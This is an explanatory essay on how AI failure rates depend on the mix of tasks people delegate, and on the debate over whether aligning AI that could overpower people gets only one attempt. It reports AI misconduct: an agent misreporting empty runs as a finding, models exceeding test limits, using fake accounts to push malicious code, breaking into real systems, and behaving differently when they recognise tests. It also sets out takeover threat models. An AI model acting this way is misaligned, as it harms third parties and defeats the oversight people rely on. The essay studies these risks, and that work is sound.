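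Failures at single steps add up over a long project. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) found that its best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the steps in a set of research projects, but finished only 3% of the projects perfectly. An agent with an independent 70% chance of completing each step would finish a ten-step project 2.8% of the time.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that employees would have to meet. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set the answer-length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a finding about the models it was testing.

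*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, including the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

Epoch removed one task, making simple charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Staff now partly hand that task over to AI, a small example of people assigning a task once success becomes likely enough. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered also lowers the test's average score, so the test can understate progress.

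### When people misjudge what AI can do

People can hand over the right tasks to AI only if they can estimate its chance of success. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators before their experiment. Of the eleven who answered a question about the programming, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did nearly all the programming without help. The collaborators were better at predicting that the research would be poor, giving the papers a median 30% chance of a favourable grade.

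As AI improves, its weaknesses may become harder to recognise. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) argues that the remaining gaps in AI's abilities no longer show up as simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. A user who has watched a model solve difficult mathematics might trust it to design a study, where its judgement is much less reliable. If people think a task has an 85% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, the 80% threshold will not exclude it.

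### Routine work and restrictions

Cheaper AI could instead raise the share of familiar tasks. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for tedious work such as filling in forms and updating customer records. If people in the invented example gave the new system 2,000 familiar tasks and the 300 unfamiliar ones, it would fail on 85 of 2,300, or 3.7%. The failure rate would drop below 5% even though people were handing over more unfamiliar work than before.

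Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz recommends the model mainly for difficult, complex or long work. The most capable models may therefore get a growing share of unfamiliar problems while AI as a whole gets a growing share of routine ones.

Users or regulators could also restrict AI to proven tasks. A hospital might let a model draft letters but never choose treatments, however well it did in tests. If such rules were common, AI could improve for years without being used on less familiar problems. The best-known restrictions of 2026 instead limited who could use a model, and they did not last long. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone two weeks after its limited release, according to TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？*.

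### Measuring ability and the mix separately

Researchers can measure how much a new model has improved by keeping the task the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A fixed task measures the gain in ability, but not what people would have chosen to do with the better model.

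For that, researchers would need regular random samples of real AI tasks, including those that run without a person. They would have to rate how familiar each task was by a standard that stayed the same over time, and check later whether the work had succeeded. With w for each kind of task's share of the total and f for its failure rate, they could then split the change in the overall failure rate into two parts:

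Σ w_old × (f_new − f_old) + Σ (w_new − w_old) × f_new

The first part is the effect of better ability on the old mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the new mix. In the invented example, the first lowers the failure rate by 3 percentage points and the second raises it by 3, so they cancel out. If the second part stayed close to zero in real data as AI improved, changes in the mix would matter little. If it raised the failure rate by about as much as better ability lowered it, AI would keep failing about as often as before.

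Nobody has published such data for AI use as a whole. Epoch AI has made a start with AI research, listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Repeating the ratings every few months would show which tasks researchers hand over to AI next, though the ratings depend on Epoch's judgement. A sample of real tasks could also show whether irreversible actions become more common as the work becomes less familiar.

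## Aligning the first AI that could overpower people: one attempt or many

Some researchers argue that people will get only one attempt at aligning the first AI that could overpower them, meaning making it pursue what its makers intend. When an AI agent writes a poor research paper, someone can try again with a better agent. If a chatbot turns out to be misaligned, its developers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT began flattering its users. But an AI able to disempower humanity might stop anyone from withdrawing it.

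### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made this argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He would have counted any method that gave people a good chance of surviving as a success. He thought researchers with unlimited attempts would find out within a century which ideas worked.

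Yudkowsky accepted that researchers can learn from weaker systems. But he argued that they can safely train and test an AI only while people could survive its mistakes, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions unlike any in its training, where it has options it never had before. Some problems may not appear until then. For example, an AI might start behaving well to deceive its developers only once it understands its situation. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, he reasoned, about half of the others will appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer trustworthy evidence.

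Researchers could try to provoke these problems early in weaker systems. This would be enough only if they foresaw every dangerous problem, reproduced it accurately, and found remedies that still worked on more capable AI.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) restated the claim for artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from experiments on weaker AI and still not learn enough. He complained that critics had taken him to mean that researchers can learn nothing from such experiments, or that they must work everything out from pure theory. He suggested "irretrievability" as a name that would be harder to misunderstand.

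One commenter on the post used the example of an asteroid heading for Earth to show which attempts are critical. The asteroid may only set a deadline, because people who start early enough can send a second mission if the first fails. A shield close to Earth would be a critical attempt, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

### Two lost spacecraft and a line of forts

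Yudkowsky's examples are projects that failed even though capable people had prepared for trouble. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

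Viking's engineers had made the software correctable in case of mistakes, but this mistake disabled the means of correction. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, because its backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Developers who plan to retrain or shut down a misaligned AI face the same danger if the AI can stop them. But Viking is a poor example of an unavoidable error because, as commenters pointed out, engineers could have found the fault on Earth, for instance by testing the update on a replica.

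Mars Observer is a better example. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and collected in the pipes, then exploded as the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA's engineers understood the physics and chemistry and had tested the equipment on the ground, but the tests did not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

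After Mars Observer failed, NASA sent another probe with copies of most of its instruments, and that probe reached Mars in 1997. Whether a failure is final depends on what is at stake, and Yudkowsky argues that with superintelligence, everyone's survival would be at stake.

His third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell within weeks. The invasion was gradual, and France had learned from the First World War, but it could not redesign its defences between the arrival of one German division and the next.

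Several commenters objected to this history. One, citing a military historian, said that the forts were meant to divert a German attack into the Low Countries, where Allied armies could meet it. The Allies did send their main forces there, but the Germans broke through farther south and encircled them. The forts therefore largely worked as intended, and the fatal error was the assumption about the Ardennes. French commanders had disregarded war games that suggested the Germans might come that way. France still had no second attempt, but its commanders could have avoided the error with information they already had.

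### A war is one-shot for both sides

Germany had only one chance in 1940 too, and its plan worked. Commenters on the post used this to argue that a one-shot situation is not necessarily hopeless. A country can make mistakes and still win a war if it makes fewer serious ones than its enemy. An AI that tried to overpower humanity would also be doing it for the first time. It could not rehearse in the real world, and some of what it needed to know might depend on chance or on data nobody had collected.

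This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the word "one-shot" alone that people will lose. It is less reassuring if the AI is much more capable than its opponents, because the sides in a war are often more evenly matched than that. The AI could also wait until its chances were good.

Failure might also be final only for people, since AI could try again after a failed takeover. One commenter doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against later ones. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 65%. People could lower those odds by learning from the first failure, but only if they acted on the lesson before the next attempt.

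### Does there have to be a critical moment?

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that many harmless actions are literally critical attempts. If someone drinks from a new bottle of water and it is fatally poisoned, they cannot learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because it is so unlikely. They also get some difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by learning enough from similar, lower-stakes situations beforehand. The concern about AI must therefore be that learning from such situations will not work.

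Carlsmith then asked whether there has to be a critical moment at all. He identified it with the point at which AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then people are protected by the limits of what AI can do, and afterwards only by what it chooses to do. He distinguished four forms of this advantage:

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | Could people stop AI from ever gaining this advantage? |
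|---|---|---|
| One AI system | It tries to take over | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| A group of AI systems working together | They all try, and they coordinate | This is harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several AI systems acting separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | This is harder still, because stopping them from communicating would not be enough |
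| Several AI systems acting separately, over a long time | They seek power one after another | This is easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and respond to each one |

Carlsmith thinks it is worth trying to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. But people might need other AIs to restrain a powerful one, for example by defending computer networks or monitoring what it does. Together, those systems might be able to overpower everyone. If AI development continues unchecked, he thinks some group of systems will likely be able to do so eventually.

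If a takeover needed several AI systems to cooperate, any one of them could block it by refusing. This offers some protection if the systems have different aims, but much less if they are copies of one model, since copies share flaws. Yudkowsky replies that several misaligned superintelligences could agree to divide the world among themselves and leave nothing for people. He adds that a plan to play them off against each other would also have to work the first time.

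Carlsmith's distinctions also show that AI developers may not know when the critical moment has come, whereas NASA knew when it was launching Mars Observer. The developers might gradually give more work to more systems until those systems were able to take over.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to the 2022 list that researchers can find out a great deal about how to align AI by running experiments and correcting their mistakes. The researcher Sam Marks thought that the phrase "first critical try" understated the importance of this work. He noted that AI systems may behave deceptively before they are good enough at it to succeed.

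Marks set out his view more fully in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 post. He accepts that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. He expects people can substantially reduce that chance by preparing with weaker AI. They can study how to align and control it, use it for further safety research, and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

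Both sides therefore agree that there will be critical attempts and that earlier experiments are useful preparation. They disagree about whether enough of what researchers learn will carry over to more capable systems. Another commenter called this a quantitative question and said Yudkowsky's post does not answer it, because historical analogies cannot show how much will carry over for AI.

Suppose 20 separate problems could each make a powerful AI catastrophically misaligned (the numbers here are invented). If researchers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one in weaker systems, and any problem they miss is fatal, their chance of success is only 12%. If they have a 99% chance for each, it is 82%. It is also 82% if they have a 90% chance for each but a missed problem has only a 10% chance of being fatal. Someone who expects researchers to learn a lot from weaker systems can therefore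 be very pessimistic or fairly optimistic, depending on how many problems they think researchers will miss and how likely each of those is to be fatal.

The essay *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* gives reasons for optimism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) An AI that does something useful usually keeps doing it when developers make it more powerful, and limits that hold for a weak system can also hold for a strong one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any person at the board game Go but never started playing chess. This example applies less well to AI agents, because AlphaGo could only choose moves in Go, while companies want agents that can use almost any software.

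Nielsen (2025) gives a broader reason in *ASI existential risk*. People have mostly allowed new technologies and dealt with problems as they arose. This was difficult with asbestos and leaded petrol, but it has worked for thousands of other innovations. Nielsen thinks it will work for AI in the short term but be much harder to rely on later, because AI's abilities may improve faster than institutions can adapt.

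A longer comment on Yudkowsky's post gives several reasons why lessons might not carry over. Each new model differs from the last in many ways, and even small changes to a rocket's design have caused major failures. An AI that works for months alongside thousands of copies of itself will also meet ideas and arguments that never came up in testing, and might change its aims. The most important difference from other engineering is that a capable AI may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

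In another invented example, researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and then it passes all their tests. If a misaligned model that couldn't recognise tests would pass only 5% of the time, the chance that this one is misaligned falls to about 1%. If a misaligned model would recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 19%. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise those too.

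### Evidence from recent models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. The first is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, so the report relies partly on lessons from those models applying to newer ones. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

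Such assessments can go out of date quickly. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low and argued that it would stay very low for future models within certain limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes, notes that the company's August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

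METR then reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

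METR's reason for agreeing matters more to this dispute than the rating does. A model that is safe because it is weak provides little assurance about a stronger one. Evidence that alignment training had made the models safe would have given researchers more reason to expect the next model to be safe.

Developers have also had survivable failures to learn from. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

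Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Better training would mean that developers found a flaw in one model and reduced it in the next, as Christiano and Marks would hope. But if the models behaved better because they were more aware of being tested, the improvement might disappear outside a test.

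In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed this incident and three others partly on poor security and partly on two flaws in its models. The models sometimes reasoned their way to the conclusion that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in reports on earlier models, so observing weaker models had provided useful warning, but not enough to prevent the incidents.

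A survivable failure is also useful only if someone notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where its models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

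Once developers notice a failure, they can respond to it. After an agent OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

To measure how much carries over from weaker models to stronger ones, researchers could write down, before testing a new model, which problems they expect it to have and which remedies they expect to work, based only on weaker models. Accurate predictions over several generations would be strong evidence for Christiano and Marks's view, while frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky's. But even a perfect record would come from models that could not have overpowered people, so it would not directly test predictions about the first model that could.

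### If AI does the alignment research

Many researchers hope to hand over much of this work to AI. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that this makes it unclear what counts as the first critical try. It could be the handover itself, the first time AI systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build. The commenter thinks most of the difficulty is in handing over to systems that will do the job well.

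Superhuman AI might do this research much better than people. It could find mistakes in safety arguments, design experiments that expose hidden problems, and develop a theory of how training shapes an AI's aims. Such a theory might hold for new systems even where lessons from older ones did not.

An AI doing alignment research would still lack the same feedback, because no AI can observe how a more capable successor behaves when it is able to overpower everyone until such a successor exists. An agent can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking a mentor who knows what is safe, but here nobody would know. People would also find it hard to check the AI's work, because no proof checker can confirm that an AI will have good aims. If the AI doing the research were itself misaligned, it might produce a convincing but wrong argument.

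One proposal is to test AI in simulated worlds, where it could fail any number of times without harming anyone. This would provide some of the missing feedback, but only if the AI did not realise the world was simulated. Critics say some behaviour may appear only in larger systems, or when an AI first acts in the real world. Developers would still have to apply what they learned correctly on their first real attempt.

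Aligning one system would not be enough, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. If two generations each had an independent one-third chance of catastrophic failure, the chance that at least one failed would be 56%. The risk would have to fall quickly for people to be safe in the long run. Suppose the first critical generation has a 1 in 4 chance of failing. If the risk then falls to 1 in 5, 1 in 6 and so on, the chance that none of the first ten generations fails is 23%, and it approaches zero as more follow. If the risk falls faster, to 1 in 9, 1 in 16 and so on, that chance is 55%, and it stays above 50% however many generations follow.

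Marks expects only a limited number of these rounds before either a catastrophe occurs or people have AI that can manage the rest safely. Nielsen warns that even a well-aligned AI might not be able to stop other developers from building less restricted systems in the meantime.

AI is already taking over some of the work of building its successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

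An AI that knew it lacked the evidence to align its successor could say so and ask for more time. According to the longer comment on Yudkowsky's post, players representing AI systems did this in several war games at the AI Futures Project. They told their companies' executives that they could not reliably align the next generation without slowing down. The executives replied that competitors would not wait and told them to do their best in the time they had.
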